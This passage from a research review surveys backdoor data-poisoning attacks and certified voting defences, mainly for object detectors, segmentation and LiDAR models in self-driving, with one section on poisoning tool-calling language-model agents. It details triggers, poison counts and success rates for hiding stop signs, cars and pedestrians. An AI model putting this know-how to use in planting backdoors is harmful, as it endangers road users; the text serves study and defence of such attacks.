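Under the assumptions of *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021), a constant number of poisoned samples is enough. The paper assumes that some model of the chosen type can label all the clean and poisoned samples as given, and that training finds such a model. The poisoned samples then act as a small training set for a second task, which is to label anything with the trigger as the target class. How well the model learns that task depends on the number of poisoned samples, regardless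 of how many clean samples there are.

Manoj and Blum measure a model type's spare capacity by how many groups of unusual inputs it could label arbitrarily while still labelling all normal data correctly. If this number is zero, a backdoor in their sense is impossible. If it is at least one, the attacker can succeed with a poison count of order

$$m \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(d_{\text{VC}} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

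where $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail and $\delta$ is the probability that the whole attack fails. The VC dimension $d_{\text{VC}}$ is the largest number of points that models of this type can label in every possible way. The size of the clean dataset does not appear.

The count is constant but can be large. A linear classifier for CIFAR-10's small colour images has 3,072 inputs and a VC dimension of 3,073. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 31,000 samples, multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify. Yang and colleagues needed only 20 images for their backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network. The formula gives a sufficient number, and the true minimum may be far lower. The formula's number also grows with the complexity of the model, whereas larger language models did not need more poisoned documents.

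Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of poisoned samples needed to one in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. Their attacker adds a single sample that points in a random direction and is large enough to outweigh all the clean data in that direction. For linear classifiers, the sample size their proof requires, measured by magnitude, grows roughly in proportion to the number of clean samples. Ordinary image files limit pixel brightness, so an image's pixel values could not be scaled up a millionfold. Much smaller samples were enough in the researchers' tests, but the researchers did not examine whether a filter would detect them.

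Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, treat a trigger as a feature like any other, such as a cat's ears. They define the strength of a feature as the change in the model's output when one more training example contains it:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k),$$

where $g(k)$ is the average output on examples with the feature after training on exactly $k$ of them. Pictures of a rare dog breed have a large effect on how the model classifies that breed, because it has little else to learn from. One more picture of grass changes almost nothing. A trigger resembles the rare breed, since no clean sample contradicts it.

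Khaddaj and colleagues put a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10's images, changed their labels, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The more poisoned images a half contained, the more strongly the model favored the attacker's answer. In another setting, with 5% poison, the halves already contained so many poisoned images that adding more had no effect. The halves were all the same size, so the experiment shows the effect of each extra poisoned image but not whether adding clean data weakens it.

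If a trigger is just a feature, no method can recognise one without assuming something about what normal data look like. Khaddaj and colleagues made hats work as a trigger by pasting them onto correctly labelled pictures of cats. They also found that adding a tennis ball to pictures of other things makes an ordinary image classifier label them "tennis ball", although nobody had tampered with its training data.

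### Guarantees from a vote

A defender can limit the influence of each sample without recognising the poison. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this in three steps:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training sample to one of $k$ parts. The rule looks only at the sample itself, so adding a sample never moves the others.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. All $k$ models classify a new image, and the answer with the most votes wins.

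A poisoned sample ends up in one part and can affect only one model. In the worst case that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. With $n_1$ votes for the leader and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the attacker therefore needs about

$$\frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}$$

poisoned samples to change the answer. Suppose 1,000 models vote on a picture of a stop sign, with 700 for "stop", 200 for "speed limit" and the rest for other signs. The attacker needs about $(700-200)/2 = 250$ samples. After 249, "stop" still leads by 451 to 449. The 250th produces a tie, which a fixed rule decides.

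Altering an existing sample counts twice, because it removes one sample and adds another, possibly in a different part. If an attacker replaces pictures on lapsed domains, the same vote guarantees safety only up to about 125 replaced images. A developer could improve on this by assigning all the pictures from a domain to the same part, so that the buyer of a domain would influence only one model, however many pictures the domain hosted.

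*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger does not cause models trained without poison to misclassify inputs. If a trigger such as a yellow square causes even clean models to misclassify an input, their vote will also be wrong.

### The price in accuracy

Each model is weak because it trains on only a small part of the data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the largest number of samples that can be added or removed with at least half of the test images still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

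| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy without poison | Guarantee for half of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

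Handwritten digits are easy enough to learn from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10, the best guarantee covers nine changes. Each altered image counts as two changes, so Yang and colleagues' 20 altered images count as 40. Single networks in Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments scored about 87% on CIFAR-10, compared with 70% here.

Part of this drawback is unavoidable. If no set of 250 samples can change a model's answer, then 250 unpoisoned pictures of a new traffic sign can't change it either. Khaddaj and colleagues similarly argue that models need features that appear in only a few training examples.

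If the attacker can change labels but not images, every model can learn from all the images, and only the labels need to be divided among the models. With the labels split into 400 parts, Levine and Feizi reached 95.8% accuracy on traffic signs and guaranteed that, for half of the test images, up to 176 false labels could not change the prediction.

Later work has strengthened the guarantees. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each sample in several models in a controlled way, which increased the share of images with a given guarantee by up to 4.77% on traffic signs. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, gained more by artificially varying the training images so that each model learned more from its part of the data. This doubled the guarantee on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic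 signs without reducing accuracy. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses the inner workings of the models to calculate the worst case for false labels, whereas the original method assumes that one poisoned sample is always enough to control a model's vote.

### Larger datasets and other tasks

Wang, Levine and Feizi also conjectured that if learning a task takes at least $n$ clean samples, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of $N/n$ poisoned samples in a training set of $N$. They proved this for several simple tasks. Voting comes close to this limit if the models that vote learn efficiently, so collecting more data should help a developer who uses voting, even if it does little for one who trains a single model.

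For web-scale image-text models, $n$ is very large. If each model needed 3 million pairs, the size of CC3M, a billion pairs would be enough for 333 models, and even a unanimous vote would guarantee safety against at most 166 added samples. An attacker buying lapsed domains in 2023 could control far more than 166 images for $60. Each model would be no better than one trained on CC3M. A car would also have to run all 333 models on every camera frame.

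Voting is more practical for fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, divided 50,000 examples of software agents calling tools among 500 copies of a small language model. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different tool; the highest possible figure was 250. The copies chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds, although running the copies in parallel would remove most of the delay. All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, and the guarantee does not cover a backdoor already in that model, which could affect every vote.

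Voting can help even when the guarantee no longer applies. In another test, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data used to teach models which answers people prefer. The success rate of one attack fell from 48.9% with a single model to 5.7% with a vote among 20 models.

None of these guarantees covers object detection. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train models on random subsets of the data with added noise, and can account for limits on both how many images the attacker changes and how much each one is changed. But their method applies only to classification and assumes the attacker can't add samples. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method of dividing the data into parts to networks of linked records.

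Models can vote only if their answers can be counted. In segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, the models could vote on each pixel separately. Voting is harder in object detection, because detectors draw different numbers of boxes in slightly different places. A developer would first need a rule for deciding which boxes refer to the same object, and a proof that poisoned models couldn't exploit that rule.

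## Experiments on object detection and segmentation

An object detector returns a list instead of a single answer. For a picture $x$ the list is

$$f(x) = \{(b_1, c_1, s_1), (b_2, c_2, s_2), \dots\},$$

where $b_j$ is a box around an object, $c_j$ is the object's class and $s_j$ is a confidence score between 0 and 1. The list can have any length and can contain the same object twice. (LiDAR detectors return similar lists with three-dimensional boxes.)

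Researchers compare a predicted box with a labelled one using intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A detection usually counts as correct if this ratio is at least 0.5 and the class is right. The standard overall score, mean average precision (mAP), rises when the detector finds more of the labelled objects and falls when it adds wrong or duplicate boxes.

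A successful attack is harder to define for a detector than for a classifier, because a classifier assigns a single label, while a detector can report both a stop sign and a speed-limit sign for the same object. If the trigger is the yellow square from BadNets, a disappearance attack makes the detector miss a stop sign that carries the square. A misclassification attack makes it report a speed-limit sign there instead. A false-object attack makes it report a nonexistent stop sign when the square is on a bare wall.

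### BadDet and its successors

Chan and colleagues describe these attacks in *BadDet* (2022), along with one in which a single trigger changes the class of every object in the picture. Their attacker edits only the training data. To make stop signs disappear, the attacker pastes the square onto a sign and deletes the sign's box from the labels. To cause a misclassification, the attacker keeps the box and changes its label to "speed limit". To create a false object, the attacker pastes the square onto an empty part of the picture and adds a box labelled "stop sign" around it.

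*BadDet+* (2026), by Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, describes three later attacks that changed this method. UBA (2023) makes objects of any class disappear, and shrinks their boxes to zero width and height instead of deleting them. Align (2023) leaves all labels correct. It pastes triggers onto the background, where there are no boxes, so that the model learns to associate the trigger with the absence of an object. Morph (2024) was developed because pasted triggers worked poorly on real traffic signs. It inserts extra objects bearing images of physical triggers into empty parts of the training pictures.

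### Two detections of one sign

Dunnett and colleagues retested these attacks and found that the usual measures had overstated their success. For misclassification, researchers had counted an attack as successful if the detector reported the target class on the triggered object. Dunnett and colleagues added a second measure, the true detection rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr[\text{target class detected}], \qquad \text{true detection rate} = \Pr[\text{true class detected}].$$

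Both rates can be high at once. The table shows BadDet's results on COCO for three detectors. DINO here is a detector, not Meta's DINOv3 backbone. The last column follows from the other two, because the share of objects reported only as the target class must lie between the difference of the two rates and 100% minus the true detection rate.

| Detector | Attack success rate | True detection rate | Target class only |
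|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.5% | 75.9% | About 24% |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.5% | 44.7% | About 55% |
| DINO | 99.3% | 58.3% | About 41% |

Whether a double detection defeats the attack depends on the rest of the vehicle's software. A planner that brakes for any possible stop sign would still brake, but one that uses only the more confident detection might not.

Earlier disappearance results had a different flaw. UBA's evaluation measured success by how far mAP fell when every object carried a trigger, which made it look as if more objects had disappeared than really had. On Faster R-CNN, mAP fell to 3.75 out of 100, but only 44% of triggered objects went undetected, because duplicate and stray boxes also lowered the score. Even the 44% may overstate the attack's effect, since it includes any objects that the detector would have missed without a trigger.

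Align's results depended on the size of the trigger. It hid 51–62% of objects when the trigger had the same fixed size in training and testing, but only 32–38% when the trigger grew and shrank with the object, as a sticker does when a car approaches. Training with triggers of random sizes raised the share of hidden objects to 55–80%, but on DINO this cut the ordinary mAP from 50.4 to 38.5, which a developer would probably notice.

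### Traffic signs with a real blue square

Dunnett and colleagues also trained detectors on the Mapillary traffic-sign images, with a blue square pasted at random positions on the signs. They then tested the detectors on Morph's photographs of traffic signs with physical triggers. The results for BadDet's misclassification attack were as follows.

| Detector | Success, pasted square | True sign detected, pasted | Success, real square | True sign detected, real |
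|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 84.9% | 67.0% | 73.5% | 84.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.0% | 97.9% | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| DINO | 83.4% | 14.4% | 75.2% | 28.7% |
| YOLOv5 | 93.3% | 7.6% | 81.2% | 17.9% |

On Faster R-CNN, the attack almost always added a false detection but almost never removed the true one. YOLOv5 detected at least 63% of the real signs with a square only as the target class, which is what an attacker would want. So poisoned data alone can produce a physical misclassification attack on some detectors.

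Morph was designed for physical triggers but had a lower success rate than BadDet on the real signs with all four detectors. Making signs disappear was much less reliable. UBA hid between 0.5% and 38% of the real signs. BadDet's disappearance attack, which deletes the boxes outright, hid about 70% with DINO but no more than 36% with any other detector.

Dunnett and colleagues attribute these differences to how each detector learns. During training, FCOS and Faster R-CNN match several predictions to each labelled object, and some of these can keep the true class. They say DINO and YOLOv5 match only one prediction to each object, so a false label affects the only matched prediction.

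### More poison, or control of the training

Poisoning more images only partly fixed these failures. Dunnett and colleagues poisoned up to 100% of the images with a suitable object, and FCOS and Faster R-CNN still produced double detections. BadDet largely suppressed the true class with DINO and YOLOv5, but only at poison rates above 50%. UBA hid more objects at higher rates, but ordinary accuracy also fell further.

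However, half of this dataset was only about 1,250 images. Dunnett and colleagues describe 50 images as about 2% of their traffic-sign training data, which implies a total of roughly 2,500. They did not test whether 1,250 poisoned images would be enough in a larger dataset.

Their own attack, BadDet+, adds a penalty to the quantity that the detector minimises in training. It applies to every predicted box that overlaps a triggered object:

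$$-\log\left[1 - \sigma(z - \tau)\right],$$

where $z$ is the detector's raw score for the true class, $\tau$ is a threshold and $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is close to zero while $z$ is well below $\tau$ and grows steadily above it, so the detector learns to withhold the true class whenever the trigger is present. On COCO, with a poison rate of 50%, BadDet+ reached 97–99% success at misclassification with a true detection rate of at most 3.2%, and hid 97–98% of objects in disappearance attacks.

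Only someone who runs the training can add such a penalty, so the results don't show what poisoned data can do alone. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that disappearance attacks require control of the training. That conclusion is too strong for DINO, because deleting the boxes hid 87–94% of the test signs that had a pasted square, while mAP fell from 59.3 to about 56.

### A mug and an umbrella

Two recent attacks use everyday objects as triggers, and both report success rates above 90%. They require very different access.

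In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) photographed a mug from many angles and pasted it into COCO images at varying sizes and positions. The detector was DETR, which also matches each labelled object to one prediction. They moved the mug across the test images in steps of 50 pixels and averaged the success rate over all positions. The average was 91% across six attack goals, including disappearance, misclassification and false objects. A BadNets-style attack trained with the trigger in one corner worked 94% of the time in that corner, but averaged only 21% over all positions.

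The attacker in *DETOUR* controls the whole training process and publishes the finished model. The poison rate was 30% for misclassification and 70% for disappearance, or about 35,000 and 83,000 of COCO's 118,000 training images. The program also chooses new poisoned images and triggers in each pass through the data, which an outsider who contributes fixed files can't do. The reported tests used pasted pictures of the mug and did not place a real one in front of a camera.

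The attacker in *CIS-BA*, by Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), changes only labels. The trigger is an arrangement of objects, in this case a person holding an umbrella overhead. A program finds it from the existing bounding boxes by checking that the top of the person's box lies between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and that both sides of the person's box lie within the umbrella's width. The attacker then relabels the person as a stop sign or deletes the person's box.

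COCO contained 1,779 images that met these conditions, or 1.5% of the training set. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on the altered labels and filmed nine videos of people with umbrellas. In six videos with varied light, distance and viewing angle, the misclassification and disappearance attacks both worked in about 99% of frames on average. In the other three, where the umbrella moved in and out of position, the averages were 95–98%. People whose umbrellas were outside the defined position set off the backdoor in 0.5–4% of frames on average, and 11% at worst. The success rate levelled off once about 0.9% of the images (roughly 1,060) were poisoned.

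This is the best evidence that false labels alone can make a detector miss a person in front of a real camera, but the test was narrow. The three videos with moving umbrellas showed two people and two umbrellas in total, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so thousands of frames amount to far fewer independent trials.

Differences between the tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with Dunnett and colleagues' finding that disappearance is unreliable. Zhao and colleagues hid one class of object, and their trigger, an umbrella, is much larger than a small blue square. They also changed every matching example in the dataset, so it contained no correctly labelled people under umbrellas. If an annotator handled only a tenth of the images, the correctly labelled examples in the other nine tenths would still train the model to detect those people.

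### False labels for pixels

The training labels for a segmentation model are images whose pixel values represent classes such as "road", "car" or "person". An attacker can erase a car by relabelling its pixels as road while leaving the rest of the scene correct. The attack success rate is the share of the chosen class's pixels that the model assigns to the false class when the trigger is present. Large objects contribute most to this figure. A rate of 60% could mean that 60% of cars vanish or that every car loses 60% of its area.

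*Hidden Backdoor Attack against Semantic Segmentation Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the earliest of these attacks. The attack relabelled people as palm trees in ADE20K, a public set of everyday scenes, and poisoned nearly 20% of the images. When the trigger was a black line added to the images, the model labelled 78–83% of the people's pixels as palm. A second version left the images unaltered and used walls as the trigger, relabelling people only when a wall was also in view. The model still labelled 72–76% of the people's pixels as palm, so editing the images added only six or seven percentage points. Walls are too common to be a useful trigger, because ordinary indoor scenes would expose the backdoor.

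Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, measured how the attack's success grows with the number of poisoned images. They used Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with 2,975 training images. In each poisoned image, they pasted a small Hello Kitty picture somewhere other than on a car and relabelled the cars' pixels as "road". In one variant, they placed the picture as close to a car as possible. In another, they placed it at random but also scrambled the labels of 50,000 other pixels, almost a tenth of the image, which forces the model to rely more on distant parts of the scene.

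| Poisoned images | Poison rate | Random position | Close to a car | Scrambled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | 27.7% | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| 89 | 3% | 43.2% | 65.7% | 85.3% |
| 149 | 5% | 62.1% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| 298 | 10% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 95.1% |
| 595 | 20% | 93.0% | 95.5% | 96.8% |

Accuracy on clean images fell by about one point at most. The variant with the trigger close to the car is fragile. At a poison rate of 1%, its success dropped from 55% to 9% when the trigger was 120–150 pixels from the car in the test. Scrambling the labels kept success at 65%, though anyone who looked at the label images would see the noise.

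Lan and colleagues also printed the trigger on a large sheet and filmed it outdoors. Across 265 frames, the three versions of the attack made the model label 60–64% of the cars' pixels as road. The physical effect is clear but partial, and a planner may still avoid a car that is only partly mislabelled.

Researchers have more recently tried to improve the triggers. *ConSeg* (2025) uses natural objects that fit the scene, such as a motorcycle. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) train a stand-in model on similar data and use it to choose the trigger's shape, size and position, as well as pairs of classes that the model easily confuses. The attacker can alter images and labels but cannot control the victim's training. On the driving dataset BDD100K, success rates ranged from 91% to 98% for four class changes: car to person, car to road, road to car and sidewalk to road.

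The trigger's shape hardly mattered, since a circle, a square, a triangle and a logo each made the model label 92–95% of car pixels as road. Position mattered more, and success fell from 94% to 70% when the trigger was beside the car instead of on it. Success also depended on the class of object. The same attack worked on 94% of car pixels but only 41% of motorcycle pixels and 1% of train pixels, because the dataset contains few trains. An attacker who wants to hide a rare object may therefore not find enough examples to poison.

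Zhang and colleagues also retested the older attacks. The black line attack had a success rate of only 18%, far below its original result, while Lan and colleagues' attack reached 83%. The datasets and classes differed from those in the 2021 study, so the drop doesn't refute that study, but it shows that an attack's success rate can fall sharply in a new setting.

Clean fine-tuning weakened these backdoors but did not remove them all. After ten passes over clean data equal to 10% of the training set, the success rate of Zhang and colleagues' attack on cars fell from 94% to 53%. In Lan and colleagues' test of the same treatment, the version with randomly placed triggers fell from 93% to 8%, but the version with triggers close to cars fell only to 55%. Brosch and Maag (2026) found in *RePAIR* that a backdoored model's internal features often still indicate a car when its final layer outputs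 "road", which may explain why clean data help at all.

### What access to the dataset achieves

An attacker who can alter both images and their labels can backdoor a segmentation model by poisoning 100 to 150 images in a training set of 3,000. With the same access, the attacker can make some object detectors misclassify objects, while other detectors produce double detections. An outsider usually can't predict which will happen because they don't know which detector the developer will train. Attacks that make an object disappear have the least predictable results, and they are the most dangerous kind when the object is a stop sign or a pedestrian.

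But few outsiders have both kinds of access. A person who buys a lapsed domain can replace pictures but can't draw boxes on them. The closest experiment to this case is Align, which hid about a third of objects when the trigger scaled with the object. Annotators, and volunteers who redraw regions in a project like comma10k, can falsify labels but usually can't add a sticker to the picture. They would need a trigger already in the images, like the umbrella, and control of most of the examples that contain it.

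The experiments also don't show how these attacks scale, because none held the number of poisoned images fixed while adding clean ones, as Souly and colleagues did for language models. The 149 images that erased most car pixels made up 5% of Cityscapes, and the roughly 1,060 that the umbrella attack needed made up 0.9% of COCO. If success depends on the number of poisoned images, a determined annotator could supply either amount to a much larger driving dataset. If it depends on the percentage, the same attacks on a dataset of ten million images would take 500,000 and 90,000 poisoned images.

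## Experiments on LiDAR and camera-LiDAR fusion

A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Each reflection becomes a point with three coordinates and an intensity $r$, which records how strongly the surface reflected the laser:

$$p_i = (x_i, y_i, z_i, r_i).$$

One scan of a street produces a point cloud, a list of around 100,000 points. A nearby car accounts for many of them, while a distant pedestrian accounts for only a few.

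Detectors differ in how they group the points. PointPillars divides the ground into squares and summarises the points in the column above each square. VoxelNet and SECOND divide the space into small blocks called voxels, which preserves more information about height. 3DSSD works on the points directly. The boxes these detectors output also give the direction each object faces.

An attacker who edits recorded scans can insert any points, but on the road the trigger works only if a real object produces similar points. Researchers have tried bulky objects, which add a recognisable cluster of points, and small objects made of material that reflects the laser unusually well.

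### Attackers who supply scans and labels

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, carried out the first backdoor attack on a LiDAR detector. The attacker knows the design of the victim's detector and contributes scans and their bounding-box labels, as the owner of a self-driving car might. The attacker wants to hide a car from the detector when it has a certain object on its roof.

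To decide where on the roof the object should go, the researchers trained a substitute detector on other scans and solved

$$\max_{c} \sum_{x} D\big(f(x),\, f(x_c)\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the substitute's internal description of the car in scan $x$, $x_c$ is the same scan with the object centred at position $c$, and $D$ is the distance between the two descriptions. The best position is the one where the object changes the description most. The researchers inserted the object's points there and deleted the boxes of the cars that carried it.

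The attack was tested on KITTI, a standard public set of driving recordings, with a detector called PIXOR. When 14% of the training scans contained a ball with a radius of 0.4 metres, the detector missed 92% of the cars with the ball. When the ball was at a random place on the roof, the detector missed 74%. At a poison rate of 2%, or about 65 scans, it still missed more than half.

An annotator can easily spot a car without a box, so in a second version of the attack, Zhang and colleagues left the boxes of all real cars in place. They added clusters of points that resemble cars to the detector but not to people, and attached the trigger to those clusters. Fifty people recruited online recognised the fake cars in only 13.5% of their observations. None of these labels is strictly false, since the clusters aren't cars, but the attacker still has to submit fabricated scans.

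The researchers then put a real cargo bag or exercise ball on a Honda and drove another car fitted with a LiDAR towards it. Detectors trained on digital versions of these objects missed the Honda in 89–97% of the scans. These figures include any scans in which a clean detector would also have missed it. When a suitcase or a cardboard box replaced the bag, the detectors still missed the Honda in 65–76% of the scans. An attacker therefore doesn't need an exact copy of the trigger, but ordinary roof luggage could set off the backdoor and expose it.

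*BadLiDet* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2023) inserted small disturbances into the raw points instead of modelling a particular object, and also altered the labels.

Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2026), in *MOBA*, looked for a less conspicuous trigger than a bag on a roof. They used a painted metal plate, about the size of a sheet of paper, disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign in a car's rear window. The plate stands out because the glass around it reflects few laser pulses back to the sensor. Their attacker edits the scans and labels of a public dataset without knowing which detector others will train on it.

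The material matters because polished metal, like a mirror, reflects most of the light away from the sensor unless the plate faces it directly, while rough white paint scatters light in all directions. The researchers calculated a typical brightness for the digital plate used in training by averaging over the possible angles. They also reduced the number of points with distance, so that a plate twice as far away had a quarter as many.

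Most of the tests aimed to make the detector draw a car's box too small. "Attack success rate" here means how much the boxes shrank, not the share of cars affected. In about 500 real recordings, the painted plate shrank the boxes by 90–94% on three LiDAR detectors. On a model that also used a camera, the figure was 96% for the painted plate, 78% for copper, 37% for aluminium and 46–51% for paper.

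Calculating the brightness carefully mattered less than these differences suggest. When Chaturvedi and colleagues gave the digital plate random intensities instead, the result on the camera-LiDAR model was still 92%.

MOBA also retested the older attacks. BadLiDet shrank the boxes by 40–50% and Zhang and colleagues' attack by 34–43%. But both had to use MOBA's flat plate, which is much smaller than a cargo bag. The comparison therefore shows that a thin plate makes a poor trigger without MOBA's method, but not that the original triggers fail.

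*MOBA* normally poisoned 15% (about 557) of KITTI's 3,712 training scans. According to its extended version (2025), poisoning 5% (about 186 scans) shrank the bounding boxes by 70% on VoxelNet.

### Sixteen scans with correct labels

*MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026) assumes a much weaker attacker, who can only leave an object next to cars on streets where data-collection vehicles drive. Whether the recordings reach the training set depends on how the fleet selects its data. If they do, annotators label the cars correctly, and the trained model is later supposed to mistake a pedestrian or cyclist who carries the object for a car.

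Without false labels linking the points to cars, the points themselves must have features that a detector associates with cars. Parsons and Li trained a 3DSSD detector as a substitute for the victim's, first on the public driving dataset nuScenes and then on cars from KITTI. They filled a ball two metres wide with 250 random points and moved the points step by step until the substitute detected a car there with high confidence. The ball doesn't look like a car, but a version with a car's proportions worked less than half as well, even though the researchers used extra guidance about what cars look like to make it.

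They then inserted the ball into scans of correctly labelled cars, copying each point four times so that enough would survive the detector's grouping. The poison rate was 0.5% of the 3,260 training scans:

$$0.005 \times 3{,}260 = 16.3,$$

which they rounded down to 16. They fine-tuned a ready-made PointPillars detector on the poisoned set and added the trigger to 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists in other scans.

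For comparison, they repeated the experiment with a ball of random points in both training and testing. The table gives averages for pedestrians and cyclists.

| Detector | Trigger | Poisoned scans | Reported as a car | Disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | Random | 16 | 42.0% | 58.0% |
| PointPillars | Optimised | 16 | 73.0% | 26.0% |
| SECOND | Random | 326 | 56.5% | 27.5% |
| SECOND | Optimised | 326 | 47.5% | 27.0% |

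The 73% combines 63% for pedestrians and 83% for cyclists. It includes cars that the detector reported up to three metres from the trigger and with a confidence as low as 0.1.

The attack transferred less well to SECOND. Parsons and Li used twenty times as much poison, a larger ball and a limit of five metres, but the random ball still produced more false cars than the optimised one. The optimised ball did better only when they required a confidence of at least 0.5 (25.5% against 8.0%).

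It is unclear how much of this effect, if any, comes from a backdoor. Parsons and Li designed the trigger to look like a car to a substitute detector trained on clean data, so it might fool a clean PointPillars too. A thousand extra points in a ball wider than a person could also hide the person without any poisoning. Parsons and Li do not report testing the trigger on an unpoisoned detector, which would separate these effects from the influence of the 16 poisoned scans.

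Their other results are mixed. Misclassification rose with the poison rate, which suggests that the poison contributed. But it peaked at 83%, only ten points higher, with 163 or more poisoned scans. The share of people and cyclists that the detector missed or mistook for cars also stayed high in most of their 360 combinations of settings, which included poison rates as low as 0.1%, or three scans.

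The effect of poisoning on ordinary accuracy is also uncertain. The poisoned PointPillars scored 6.1 points lower on clean data than the original. Parsons and Li attribute the drop to fine-tuning, because the detector with the random ball lost 7.7 points. But that detector had also trained on poisoned data, so testing their explanation would require a run with clean fine-tuning.

All the points in these experiments were digital, and each result comes from a single training run. Parsons and Li leave open whether the attack would work with a real object. They suggest mounting small reflectors on a thin frame that a person could wear or attach to a bicycle. However, the device they illustrate is only 0.4 metres wide and is meant to make a cyclist disappear. Balls up to 1.8 metres wide rarely caused misclassification as a car, so the attack in the table would need something much harder to carry.

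### Whether a second sensor protects

Zhang and colleagues suggested combining sensors as a defence because a camera can still see a car that the LiDAR detector misses, but they warned that an attacker could target both.

How well a LiDAR trigger works against a fusion system depends on where the system combines camera and LiDAR data. If each sensor has its own detector and the car reacts to any object either one reports, an attacker has to fool both detectors to hide a vehicle. Many fusion models instead merge the two kinds of data inside one network, which is trained on one set of labels. If those labels are false whenever the LiDAR trigger is present, the network can learn to rely on the trigger and disregard the camera data.

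Chaturvedi and colleagues tested MOBA's plate on MVX-Net, a camera-LiDAR fusion model, by adding the plate to the LiDAR scans and leaving the training set's camera images untouched. The clean images gave no visible protection against shrinking, as the bounding boxes shrank by 96%. They helped against disappearance, since the plate made 58% of boxes vanish on MVX-Net, compared with 95% on VoxelNet, which uses only LiDAR.

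*BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied the opposite case, in which the attacker alters the camera images and labels but not the LiDAR scans. MVX-Net projects each LiDAR point onto the image and attaches the image information at that spot. It does not use the rest of the image. The network therefore receives only a few scattered pixels of a small patterned sticker, and these differ from scan to scan, so it has little to learn from.

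The researchers avoided this problem by using a single-colour sticker, so it hardly matters which pixels survive. They placed it on the part of the car where the most LiDAR points land. An attacker on the road can't see the victim's scan, so they also trained a program to predict this area from a photograph.

The table compares BadFusion with three older attacks designed for images. Two of these, BadDet and UBA (which the BadFusion paper calls "UntarOD"), are the camera attacks that Dunnett and colleagues later retested. All four attacks poisoned 15% of the KITTI training set. The table's percentages again show how much the boxes shrank.

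| Fusion model | Optimised pattern | BadDet | UBA | BadFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net | 49.5% | 39.3% | 46.7% | 95.3% |
| Focals Conv-F | 5.5% | 6.9% | 7.9% | 90.5% |
| EPNet | 95.5% | 5.9% | 92.0% | 92.4% |

Fusion almost completely blocked the older attacks on Focals Conv-F. On MVX-Net they had some effect, but they also reduced the score on clean data from 93.8 to between 18.9 and 65.0, which any developer would notice. Two of the three older attacks worked on EPNet, which uses continuous image features that preserve more of the trigger. The protection seems to come from discarding most of the image, so a fusion model that uses more of the image may lose that protection.

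The three models date from 2019 to 2022, and many later models convert whole camera images into a bird's-eye view before merging them with the LiDAR data. If such a model keeps most of the image, EPNet's results are probably the better indication of how it would respond to a sticker.

BadFusion's own trigger was somewhat sensitive to changes in colour and size. Adding a few pixels of another colour, as on a real sticker, reduced the effect on MVX-Net from 95% to 80%, and enlarging the trigger from 15 to 20 pixels across reduced it to 62%. BadFusion added the stickers to KITTI images digitally.

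Both studies kept the trigger out of one sensor's training data. A real object on a street would appear in the camera images and the LiDAR scans, so a fusion model could learn it from both. Fusion might therefore protect less against an attacker who can only place objects than these experiments suggest.

*BadMDA* (Parsons and Li, 2025) describes another kind of attack, on vehicles that share what they perceive. A malicious vehicle sends manipulated internal features to the others and makes objects disappear without changing any labels. The attacker needs inside access to the shared system, which someone who leaves an object on the street doesn't have.

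### Poison that spreads through generated data

Developers often augment a dataset by adding artificial variations of its samples. Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*, found that one kind of augmentation strengthens poison, whereas some earlier research found that augmentation weakens it. The attacker in the 2026 study wants to make the model worse in general, so the attack uses no trigger or backdoor.

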